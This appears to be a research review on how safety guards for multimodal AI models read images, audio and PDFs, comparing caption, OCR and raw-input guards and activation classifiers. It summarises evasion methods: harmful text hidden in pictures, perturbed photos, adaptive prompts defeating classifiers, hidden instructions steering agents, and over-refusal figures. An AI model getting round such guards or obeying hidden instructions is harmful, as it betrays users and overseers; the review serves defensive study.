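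The likely cause is training. Llama Guard 3 Vision was built to judge conversations about images, where the typed words usually reveal the subject. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) likewise found that existing guards trained on pairs of text and images struggled with images alone. It also reports an F1 of zero for two text-only guards on its test of answers about images, meaning they never correctly flagged anything. A text guard can't judge a picture it doesn't receive, and the test didn't measure how these guards would have done with a caption.

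### Captions against pixels on adversarial pictures

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a guard in *GuardTrace-VL* that checks a user's question and picture together with the model's written reasoning and final answer. For comparison, they replaced each picture with a caption from another model and gave the resulting text to three text guards.

The most relevant test set, MMJ-Eval, has 500 cases built around jailbreak images. These are the F1 scores:

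| Guard | Received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GuardTrace-VL, 3 billion parameters | Pixels | 92.4 |
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | Caption | 88.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | Pixels | 87.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Pixels | 81.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Pixels | 58.9 |
| The model GuardTrace-VL started from, untrained | Pixels | 53.3 |

Xiang and colleagues may be right that captions can't fully convey the visual cues that matter for safety, but this table is weak evidence for it. The text guard with a caption beat every guard that saw the image except their own, GuardTrace-VL, which gained 39 points from training and leads the caption guard by 3.5 points. The two guards also differ in training data, since only GuardTrace-VL was trained on data made by the same process as the test. The paper doesn't include a second copy of GuardTrace-VL trained on captions, which would have isolated the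 effect of the image.

All the guards also received the model's reasoning and answer, which often discuss what is in the picture, so the text guards had information about it beyond the captions. A filter that runs before the model doesn't have this text, so captions would probably do worse there.

For pictures of text, whether a guard receives the content can make a total difference. In their August 2026 study, *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (not the team behind the Baidu OCR system) sent 100 harmful requests to a model twice. They first typed the requests, then put the same words in a picture, in plain type with no disguise, along with a neutral typed sentence.

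| Guard | Blocked when typed | Blocked as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text only | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, text only | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B, text and images | 99 | 99 |

The text guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as pictures. They gave the same verdict whatever the picture contained, because the software dropped the picture before it reached them.

This is strong evidence against leaving pictures unchecked, but not against extracting text, since the text guards had no OCR tool. An inexpensive extractor would probably have restored most of those blocks, because the requests were in plain type. The experiment didn't include a text guard with OCR, which is the setup most companies would want to know about. Testing that setup on writing like SmuggleBench's, where OCR may fail, would be even more informative.

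### What raw-input guards get wrong

*Omni-UBench*, from October 2026, has no transcripts or captions either, but it provides the most complete evidence on how guards behave when they take the input directly. It tested 15 models, some of them general models given a prompt and others trained as guards.

Sound and pictures are not a problem in themselves. On two collections that come in several forms, the models caught on average 86% of harmful typed inputs, 90% of spoken ones and 89% of images. Video was much worse at 42%. (These averages include a few models that flag nearly everything.)

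Cases are harder when a harmless sentence and a harmless picture are dangerous in combination. On a set of such pairs, average recall was 39%, and OmniGuard-7B, one of the better guards overall, caught 8%. A filter on extracted text is supposed to be at its greatest disadvantage here, but guards with the full input also missed most of these pairs.

Adversarial content separated the models more than ordinary content did. The benchmark gives each model one safety score for plain requests and another for jailbreaks, on a scale of 100:

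| Model | Ordinary content | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5, prompted | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| OmniGuard-7B, trained as a guard | 73.6 | 60.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, prompted | 61.8 | 33.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, after guard training | 78.7 | 80.8 |

Large general models performed well, and guard training more than doubled MiniCPM's score on jailbreaks. But after the training, MiniCPM also flagged 96% of the silent control recordings, up from none. Guard training also raised the larger Qwen3-Omni's false-alarm rate on controls with blank images from 19% to 49%. Both models had apparently learned to react to something other than harmful sounds and pictures, so their higher jailbreak scores overstate how well they interpreted the input.

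Typed words can mislead these guards in the same way. When the researchers paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions worded like those in known jailbreaks, the models wrongly flagged 46% of the pairs on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37%. OmniGuard-7B wrongly flagged only 3%, but it also missed more than half of the harmful inputs that combined text with an image.

False alarms on everyday material varied just as widely. OmniGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model, but on harmless spoken questions from an ordinary test of voice assistants, the first flagged 2% and the second flagged 37%. A voice service that replaced its transcript filter with GuardReasoner-Omni-7B would block more than a third of such questions. Which raw-input guard a service uses can therefore matter more than whether it checks raw input or text.

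### Counting only the refusals a guard adds

A guard's block rate can make it look more useful than it is, because the model behind it also refuses harmful requests. Suppose a guard blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the model alone would refuse 70, including 50 of the 60 that the guard blocks. Together they stop 80, which is 10 more than the model would refuse alone.

Zhang and colleagues describe how to separate a guard's blocks from the model's own refusals. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never runs. An evaluator can count those messages by exact match, then have a judge count the model's refusals among the requests that got through. The evaluator can do this with stored responses, without running a new experiment.

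In these tests, the guard's share of all refusals depended on what it received. When the harmful words were in a picture and the guard took only text, its share was 0%. When the requests were typed in an encoded form, WildGuard blocked 28–30 out of 100 and the models refused another 34–44, so the guard's share was 41–45%. Its share was 99% when the evaluator showed it the plain request behind the encoded one, which can't happen in practice.

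That last setting closely resembles some tests of extraction, in which an evaluator gives a text guard the script of a spoken request or the error-free text of a meme. The guard then receives words that a real extractor might have missed. The MuTox comparisons avoided this by using Whisper's transcripts.

The share alone doesn't show how much a guard adds. In the example above, the guard produces 60 of the 80 refusals, a share of 75%, but 50 of those requests would have been refused anyway. To find the 10 that it added, an evaluator also has to run the model without the guard on the same requests:

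added refusals = refusals with the guard − refusals without it

Zhang and colleagues also ran this baseline, measuring harmful answers instead of refusals. WildGuard's 28–30 blocks reduced harmful answers by only 9–20 per 100, because many of the requests it blocked would not have produced a harmful answer anyway.

The benefit of a raw-input guard depends on the model in the same way, and is much larger for Pixtral-12B than for Qwen3-VL-8B. When the harmful requests came as pictures, Qwen gave harmful answers to only 6% of them with no guard at all. The multimodal guard blocked 99% of these requests, but it could prevent at most six harmful answers per 100. With Pixtral, the same guard cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%, while the two text-only guards left them at 59% and 61%.

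A false alarm should likewise count against the guard only if the model would have answered the harmless request. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the safest-looking configurations of ECSO, which replaces a picture with a caption, refused 74–100% of harmless requests on Google's Gemini models.

This subtraction doesn't apply to a platform that moderates what people post, because there is no model after the filter to refuse what it misses. Every extra detection therefore counts. Most of the speech studies above are about this kind of moderation, so their recall figures can't be read as harm prevented in a voice assistant.

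### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Inputs compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seamless* and Costa-jussà and colleagues | Speech and Whisper transcripts, same classifier | Nearly level on AUC; transcripts 5–10 points higher on recall | Text classifiers chose most of the candidate clips |
| *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* | Transcripts with and without sound, four classifiers | Sound reduced false alarms on group mentions but gave the worst F1 | No significance tests; a text-only classifier also had few false alarms |
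| *AudioGuard* | Waveform detector plus transcript, against prompted audio models | 0.871 against 0.740 and 0.672; about level on content for several sets | Trained system against untrained judges; some scores contradict the metric |
| *From Recognition to Reasoning* | Meme text, meme image, and both | 74.1%, 80.3% and 83.9% correct | The image includes the text; the models differ in size |
| Xiang and colleagues | Captions and pixels | Best guard with pixels 92.4, best with captions 88.9, GPT-5 with pixels 87.6 | Different models and training; guards also read the answer |
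| Zhang and colleagues | The same words typed and as a picture | Text guards fell from 100 and 81 blocks to 0; a multimodal guard stayed at 99 | No text guard with OCR |
| *Omni-UBench* | Raw inputs only, 15 models | Large models handled jailbreaks well; many guards flagged harmless or empty inputs | No transcripts or captions for comparison |

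## How closely can a guard match the model's own perception?

The raw-input guards in these tests received the same file as the model, but each resized and encoded it in its own way. A guard can match the model's perception more closely by sharing more of the model's processing. Each shared step removes a source of disagreement but requires more access to the model.

| What the guard shares | Differences this removes | Differences that remain | Access needed | Extra computing |
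|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Content lost in transcription or captioning | Resizing, document handling, encoding | None | A second multimodal model |
| The preprocessed input | Resizing, page images against extracted text, discarded audio | Encoding | The exact input that the service prepares | A second multimodal model |
| The encoder's output | Encoding | How the guard and the model use the vectors | The encoder or its output | A classifier, or the rest of a guard model |
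| The model's internal state | The model's processing up to the chosen layer | What later layers do, and the classifier's own mistakes | The model's activations as it runs | Usually very little |

*OmniGuard*, the guard model for text, images, video and audio described earlier, shares only the file with the main model. It has 3 or 7 billion parameters, depending on the version, and a service has to run both it and the main model on every upload. A guard that receives the file may still not use all of it. AudioGuard, for example, receives the recording but judges the words from a transcript.

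A company that runs both the guard and the model can send the same preprocessed copy to both with almost no extra work. Any detail missing from the guard's copy is then also missing from the model's, though the guard may resize its copy again if its encoder needs a different size. A developer who rents a model through an API has to imitate the vendor's resizing rules, which the vendor may change.

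A service can end up with the same encoder in its guard and its model without planning to. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that Llama Guard 3 Vision derives from Llama 3.2 and Qwen-Guard from Qwen2.5-VL. A service that pairs Qwen-Guard with Qwen2.5-VL therefore has nearly the same encoder in both, unless the guard's training changed it. Which encoder they share also matters. *Readout Blindness* (2026) estimated object positions in the same set of pictures from the output of two encoders. The estimates contradicted the correct answer 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with SigLIP2.

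### The same vectors, used differently

A guard and a model that share an encoder can still reach different conclusions, because the model can fail to use information that its image vectors contain. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) tested two open models on the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When a model answered wrongly, the team checked whether its vectors for the image contained evidence of both the object and the right answer. They did in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

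A guard that works from the same vectors might use that information and flag content that the model itself did not use. It could also miss something that the model does use. Training matters a great deal here, since the two guards compared earlier have the same base model but very different false-alarm rates.

### Classifiers on internal states

A guard can match the main model's perception most closely by classifying the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing an input. To build such a guard, researchers run the model on thousands of examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless and save the activations from one or more layers, often at the last token of the input because that position can draw on everything before it. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved activations, leaving the main model unchanged.

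Finally, they choose a threshold on a separate set of examples. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), for instance, looked for settings that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most one harmless example in 1,000. In use, the classifier scores activations that the model has to compute anyway, before the model starts its answer.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (September 2026) tested a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They used only text prompts and one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. For each prompt, the classifier took 4,096 numbers from the model's final layer. It had six layers and 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the model's size. It caught 98.5% of harmful examples in the WildJailbreak dataset (F1 0.991) and 81.4% in both BeaverTails (F1 0.827) and AEGIS 2.0 (F1 0.835). Earlier papers report that WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters,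 had F1 scores of 0.844 on BeaverTails and 0.819 on AEGIS 2.0. The classifier ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate an answer.

The near-perfect score on WildJailbreak is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the team used only the dataset's plain requests and left out the adversarial ones. The experiment also doesn't test the paper's argument that internal states give defenders an advantage because an outside attacker can't observe them, though that argument may be right.

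An attacker who does know about the classifier can defeat it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a simple classifier on a middle layer of a text model. The classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUC of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts that an attack had adapted to it. The adapted prompts scored in the range typical of harmless ones.

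### Equivalents for pictures and sound

Azov and colleagues tested the method on small models that accept images. Their detector compares an input's activations with stored ones from about 65,000 labelled examples. At each layer it calculates the share of the nearest stored examples that are malicious, then averages those shares over a range of layers. The table compares three versions with two separate models acting as judges:

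| Detector | Picture jailbreaks missed | Picture injections missed | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5's internal state | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3's internal state | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2's internal state | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini as judge | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 38% | 75% | 0% |

The 11% false-alarm rate for Phi-3.5 is over a hundred times the limit that the researchers set on their validation examples. Another configuration of the same detector scored an F1 of 0.99 on the same pictures with no false alarms. A service would have to choose a configuration before seeing real traffic, so it can't count on getting the better result.

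The Gemma-3 detector missed all 140 injections from one source, while the Phi-3.5 detector caught every one. Averaging Gemma-3's activations over the whole input, instead of taking the last position, caught 76% of the same injections. A classifier on a model's internal states can therefore miss information that those states contain.

Searching the stored examples also takes time. Processing a picture took 0.5 to 2 seconds, not counting the image encoder. A compressed version cut one model's search from about a second to under 50 milliseconds, with nearly the same results.

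A system from the University of Washington and Microsoft, also called *OmniGuard* but unrelated to the guard model above, covers both images and audio. Its classifier was trained at the layer where a picture and its caption, or a recording and its transcript, produce unusually similar activations. It was 88% accurate on images and 93% on audio. On text prompts, it was about 120 times faster than the fastest separate guard. The audio result may not hold for real voices, because the same speech generator produced the training recordings and most of the test recordings.

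Audio models can also retain signs of risk that don't affect their answers. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the AEGIS 2.0 dataset) examined six audio-language models and found that a simple classifier could use their middle and late layers to tell successful jailbreaks from harmless requests. In Qwen2-Audio, the paper's detailed example, the words that usually begin a refusal had almost no chance of being the next word, even in the last layers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found a similar gap in text guards, whose internal states contained signs of risky sequences of actions that their verdicts missed.

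AEGIS uses the signal from a middle layer to activate small added components in later layers, which make a refusal more likely. This cut the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when the training data excluded the benchmark being tested. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, which the paper calls marginal, but for one model, Voxtral, they rose from 3.2% to 10.9%.

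Liao and colleagues also tried running the audio through Whisper first, with Qwen2-Audio as the main model. This reduced unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on a benchmark of conversations between several speakers, but raised them from 16.7% to 31.1% on another benchmark. AEGIS kept the rate below 1% on all three benchmarks.

### Is the classifier detecting harm?

A classifier can do well in these tests without recognising harmful content. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) put banners with malicious instructions on screenshots and gave the screenshots to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was acting as a web agent. A classifier using the model's internal states separated these screenshots from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998.

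They then replaced the instruction with scrambled letters in the same banner. The classifier scored 0.998 again, and it separated malicious banners from scrambled ones no better than chance (0.489). It was somewhat better at separating malicious banners from harmless instructions (0.718), so the meaning may have had some influence. With only 20 test sequences, these comparisons are imprecise. But a service that relied on the first figure could block ordinary banners.

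AEGIS may have the same problem. Its harmless training examples were clean synthetic speech, while its harmful ones included altered audio and conversations between several people. The classifier could have learned partly from how the recordings sounded. The test for unnecessary refusals also used clean synthetic speech, so it wouldn't show whether AEGIS refuses harmless requests recorded in a noisy room.

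### Guards that flag harmless pictures

An attacker can also make a guard raise false alarms. In August 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that slight changes to harmless photos led four open multimodal guards to flag them. The guards flagged 70–86% of realistic requests that included an altered photo, depending on the guard, the photos and the size of the change. With the original photos, they flagged at most 0.4%. In tests on two of the guards, the researchers could also choose which kind of violation the guard reported, such as violence or sexual content, in 77–81% of cases.

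An attacker could harm ordinary users by posting altered photos online. People who reused them in legitimate requests would get refusals for pictures that look normal, and a service might then penalise their accounts. If this happened often, people would lose trust in the guard, and some might disable it.

The researchers had full access to the guards' weights, so the results don't show that the same attack would work on a proprietary guard. Compressing or blurring the photos helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78% to between 61% and 71%. Using a different guard helped far more, since photos altered for one guard triggered the others in only 0.7–3.7% of cases. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders.

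### Shared blind spots or independent readers?

That result points to a cost of matching the model closely. If the guard shares the model's encoder, a change that distorts the model's reading will usually distort the guard's too, while a guard with a different encoder may be unaffected. The developers of the Washington *OmniGuard* acknowledge that their classifier may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand an input. It caught only 0.4% of harmful requests shown as pictures of encoded text, while Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate guard, caught 98.8%. (Llama Guard may simply have reacted to the odd-looking text.)

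If neither the guard nor the model can read a request, the guard's failure matters little. The failure is serious when the model understands a request well enough to comply, but its internal state resembles the state for a safe request. Something like this happened in the caption experiments described earlier, when models received pictures instead of captions. An independent guard might do better on such pictures if its mistakes differ from the model's.

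How much an independent guard helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two guards' misses. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the share of harmful inputs that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed apply to pairs of safeguards. With two guards that each miss 10%, both miss 1% if their errors are unrelated and 5.5% if ρ is 0.5.

The available measurements suggest that errors are far from independent. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models on questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. In the example above, those values would leave 7.0% and 5.8% of harmful inputs uncaught, so choosing a guard from another family would help only slightly. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent ones.

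Studies of language models, mostly on text, also find that different models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten language models acting as judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

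Different encoders can still make the same mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

However, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between models with different architectures on college-level questions. Bugaud's own results also suggest that a second reader could help. The best model was wrong on about 8% of questions, but all 17 models were wrong together on only 1.1%, so when the best model failed, at least one other was usually right.

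The two sides mostly measure different things. Small computed changes to a picture exploit a particular encoder, so a guard with a different encoder has a good chance of being unaffected unless the attacker targets both. Content that is hard to read or judge tends to make many models fail at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this with text. Differences in how readily the undefended model complied with each harmful request explained 71% of the association between failures, excluding pairs that included the guard model. None of these studies measured how often multimodal guards miss the same harmful pictures or recordings, which a service would need to know.

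A second guard can help even if it makes similar errors. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the separate guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, although 19% of attacks of a second kind succeeded. Most of the other safeguards, including both classifiers on internal states, made no clear difference. Each added check can also cause false alarms. With all seven safeguards running together, the system refused 83% of harmless test prompts.

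## What can be done when the readings may differ?

Some defences keep the guardrail and the model from getting different content. Others limit the damage when this happens. The table shows what each defence does in three of the four cases set out earlier. It leaves out the fourth, in which the extracted text lacks the harmful content and the model doesn't perceive it either, because the model then has nothing to act on.

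| Defence | Both register the harm | Only the extracted text contains it | Only the model registers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same converted copy for filter, model and user | No effect | Fewer false alarms | Fewer misses, but extraction errors remain |
| Extracted text for the model too | No effect | The model now receives it | Can't happen |
| Comparing several readings | No warning if they agree | May give a warning | Gives a warning if another reader registers it |
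| Checking the output | A second chance to block | No effect | Can block a harmful answer |
| Confirming sensitive actions | Can stop the action | No effect | Can stop the action |
| Training the model to refuse | The model may refuse | No effect | The model may refuse |

### Convert each file once

With common preprocessing, a service converts each upload once and gives the same copy to the filter, the model and the user. It would shrink the photo of the handwritten note, then run OCR on the small copy and display that copy in the chat. It would turn a PDF into page images and ignore the text stored in the file. For a voice message, it would run any speech detector before sending the audio to the recogniser and the model.

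This deals with differences caused by resizing and file formats, but not with extraction errors. OCR can still miss a faint pencil line in the small copy even when the model responds to that line.

A developer who uses a model hosted by a vendor also has to keep the vendor from converting the file again. For instance, the developer can shrink images to the vendor's size limit before sending them.

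The evidence for common preprocessing is mostly indirect. None of the 25 PDF mismatches described earlier affected Gemini's web chat while it used page images, but that study did not measure a guardrail's miss rate with and without common preprocessing. The main drawbacks are slow page rendering and illegible small print. The preview that Trail of Bits recommends helps only if someone looks at it. A public platform can apply the same idea by publishing the copy its moderator checked instead of the original, with some loss of picture quality.

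### Give the model only the text

A more drastic option is to give the model only the extracted text. If OCR misses a line in the note, the model can't act on that line because it never receives it. But the classifier can still misjudge the text, and any words the extractor invents now reach the model as if the user had written them.

Text substitution discards everything the extractor leaves out. The model couldn't tell a user what is wrong with the plant in a photo unless the caption mentioned the spots on its leaves. With speech, the model would lose the speaker's voice and tone. Text substitution therefore suits services whose users only want the words, such as invoice entry.

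ECSO, the caption method described earlier, loses less because it replaces the picture only after the model has judged its own answer harmful. A service could instead refuse at that point. When Gou and colleagues tried this with LLaVA, its MMBench score was 63.8, compared with 64.2 with captions. The captions made little difference to the score because LLaVA rarely flagged harmless questions.

ECSO's protection depends on where the harmful content is. In tests on the same LLaVA model, *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) found that ECSO cut attack success to about 10% for pictures of text and for adversarial perturbations, but was ineffective against attacks that relied mainly on typed text.

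Some tests have made ECSO look better than it is against typed attacks. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests in typed prompts and ran ECSO on two open models. When ECSO received the plain request behind the disguise, attack success fell by 8 to 38 percentage points. When it received only the attacker's prompt, as it would in a real service, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was statistically significant. Much of the gap came from ECSO's last step, in which the model answered the plain request instead of the disguised one. The team also reproduced the blank-image effect mentioned earlier, with attack success falling from 56% to 16%, but those tests also supplied the plain request, so the effect may not carry over to a deployed system.

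### Compare several readings

A guardrail can combine tools that extract different information from the same input. The system in *DefenSee* (2025) extracts the text from a picture with OCR and has GPT-4o describe two altered versions of the picture, one focused on foreground objects and the other on readable text. It then judges the threat mainly from the resulting text. *AudioGuard* gives two reasons for separating its sound detector from its transcript check. First, a single model would need many recordings labeled for both sound and content, which are expensive to collect. Second, services have different needs. A voice-cloning company may mostly need to check who is speaking, while a voice chat service may mostly need to check the words.

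A service can also compare the readings and treat a difference as a warning. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, took this idea from software engineering, where separate teams write the same program so that a flaw in one version is unlikely to be in the others. They ran each recording through the speech recogniser they wanted to protect and up to three others, scored how similar the transcripts sounded, and trained a classifier on the scores. With three extra recognisers, the classifier missed 0.21% of adversarial recordings and flagged 0.04% of harmless ones.

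The harmless recordings were clean readings from audiobooks, on which recognisers rarely disagree. Overall accuracy fell below 80% when the researchers used Kaldi, which was less accurate on ordinary speech, as the extra recogniser. Today's recognisers are similarly less accurate on whispers, dialects and mixed languages, so a disagreement check would flag people whose speech they already handle badly.

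The readings can also differ on harmless printed text. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five open vision-language models with traditional OCR on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The models made errors that the OCR tools did not, such as repeating text endlessly or switching to another script. A service that compared the two readings would get false warnings about such books.

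An attacker who knows about the comparison can also try to make the readings agree. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes a check that needs less computation because it runs one recogniser on both the original recording and an altered copy. Attackers who knew how the check worked could easily defeat simple alterations. Alterations that rebuilt the sound from a compressed description were harder to defeat, and attackers had to make changes loud enough for people to hear.

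Sometimes every reading is correct and the harm comes from combining them. In the tests on LLaVA, two defences based on consistency checks, CIDER and MirrorCheck, struggled against attacks that split their content between the picture and the typed text. More than a quarter of the attacks in one collection succeeded against them.

Better extraction would reduce both disagreements and misses. *ArmorOCR* (2026) reports training that gave a model the highest average scores in the paper's comparison on SmuggleBench and another benchmark of disguised text, while the model's general OCR scores stayed about the same. The model also learned to locate the text, so it is less likely to have learned only to recognise the style, as the fine-tuned model in the SmuggleBench study had.

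### How many warnings would be real?

Suppose a platform gets 1,000,000 uploads a day, 100 of them hostile, and a disagreement check catches 90% of the hostile ones and flags 2% of the rest.

- Hostile uploads flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- Harmless uploads flagged: 2% of 999,900 = 19,998
- Total flagged: 20,088, of which 0.45% are hostile

In general, if π is the share of uploads that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are real is

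πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, f matters far more than d. Perfect detection would add only 10 real warnings to the 90. For half the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.009%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about network monitors and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits their performance.

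Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on detectors that search records of an agent's tool calls for signs of prompt injection. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of test sets that also included normal samples. When attacks occurred in 2% of sessions, one of their own detectors had a respectable AUC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Hostile uploads in the example above are 200 times rarer than those attacks.

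The platform shouldn't block uploads on this warning alone, because it would reject 222 harmless files for every hostile one. Having people review every flagged file isn't practical either. At 30 seconds each, 20,088 files a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

A second check is more realistic. If it catches 95% of the hostile files that reach it and flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 hostile and 200 harmless files remain flagged, which one person could review in under two and a half hours. These figures depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If messy handwriting triggered the warning, running a similar OCR tool again probably won't help much, but a close-up of the disputed line might. The 10 hostile files that the first check missed never reach the second.

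Anthropic uses this kind of cascade to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. A later version replaced the small classifier with one that uses the model's internal states, and the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. These classifiers detect a narrow range of content, so a general check on pictures may not reach such a low rate.

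The operator also has to choose the threshold in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, reports how many attacks each detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate. It notes, however, that it set the threshold on the same harmless files it used for testing, which favours the detectors. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats 0.1% as a more useful target for deployment, though even that rate would mean 1,000 false alarms a day on the example platform.

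### Check what the model produces

An output check examines the model's answer, so it doesn't depend on reading the upload correctly. If OCR misses a pencilled request for weapon instructions and the model complies, the instructions appear in the answer as ordinary text that a classifier can examine. But if the answer is spoken, the service may need speech recognition again to check it.

Some harmful answers look harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to substitute innocent terms for dangerous ones, so that the answer made sense only alongside the prompt. They replaced separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is about half the rate, though the counts are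 small. This first version also cost about 50% more to run. If the prompt includes a picture, an exchange classifier that gets only the OCR text may lack the context it needs to judge the answer, because the model can draw on the whole picture.

Timing is another difficulty. If a service checks the finished answer before showing it, the user has to wait. If it displays the answer as the model writes it and checks afterwards, the user may already have read something harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard that scores the answer as it appears, so it has to judge unfinished sentences. The paper also warns that in typical training data nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A guard can therefore do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer, but it would then fail whenever it couldn't read the prompt.

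A fixed rule is enough for a few kinds of output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter blocked answers containing text from the instructions, whether alone or with other defences. But they counted a leak only when a secret or a stretch of the instructions appeared word for word, which is almost exactly what the filter blocked. If the model had encoded a secret, the filter could have missed it and the test might not have counted it. Swept AI, which sells tests of such defences, co-wrote the paper.

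Output checks also miss answers that are wrong but not harmful in themselves. A false tumour report caused by imperceptible text on a scan looks like any other tumour report. Blocking the model's final message also won't help if the model has already sent someone's calendar to a stranger.

### Limit what a file can make the model do

A service can require the user's approval before text in a picture or recording triggers a sensitive action. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for sending emails outside the organisation, changing access permissions, running scripts and sharing data. It also advises giving the model access only to the tools and data it needs.

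The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published similar advice in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, explains that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because language models don't separate instructions from data. Developers should therefore rely on ordinary code to limit a model's actions, not just on keeping malicious content away from it. For example, the post recommends that a model processing someone's content have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that opens a supplier's PDF could then do only what the company would let the supplier do.

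Code can stop a model that has processed an outside file from sending an email without approval. This works even if every reader misses the hidden text, because the code only needs to record that the model has processed the file. The code should also write the approval request itself, showing the real recipient and the attached data, since a model that has followed a hidden instruction might describe the email misleadingly.

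Requiring approval is inconvenient. People who are asked often get into the habit of clicking "yes", and an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask. A service could ask less often by requiring approval only when a disagreement check has flagged the file. With 20,088 flags a day, an extra click is far easier to justify than a block, but files that the check misses would go through without approval.

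Limits on a model's actions do little against jailbreaks, because the user would approve the action and often wants only an answer. They also don't stop a hidden instruction from distorting a summary. David C advises logging inputs, outputs and tool calls, since failed calls can reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. He also suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

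### Train the model to refuse in every format

The main model is the last defence against a jailbreak that the filter can't read. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to six models as typed text, as pictures of the words, and as synthetic speech if the model accepted it. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Text | Picture | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
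| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | – |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% |

For direct requests, the format made little difference except with GPT-4o. None of GPT-4o's valid answers to pictures fully complied, and the refusal rate excludes empty or unusable responses. But a model that refuses most direct requests can still give in to a persistent attacker. When an automated attacker kept rewriting the typed requests, its most effective strategy got full compliance on 46–93% of them, depending on the model.

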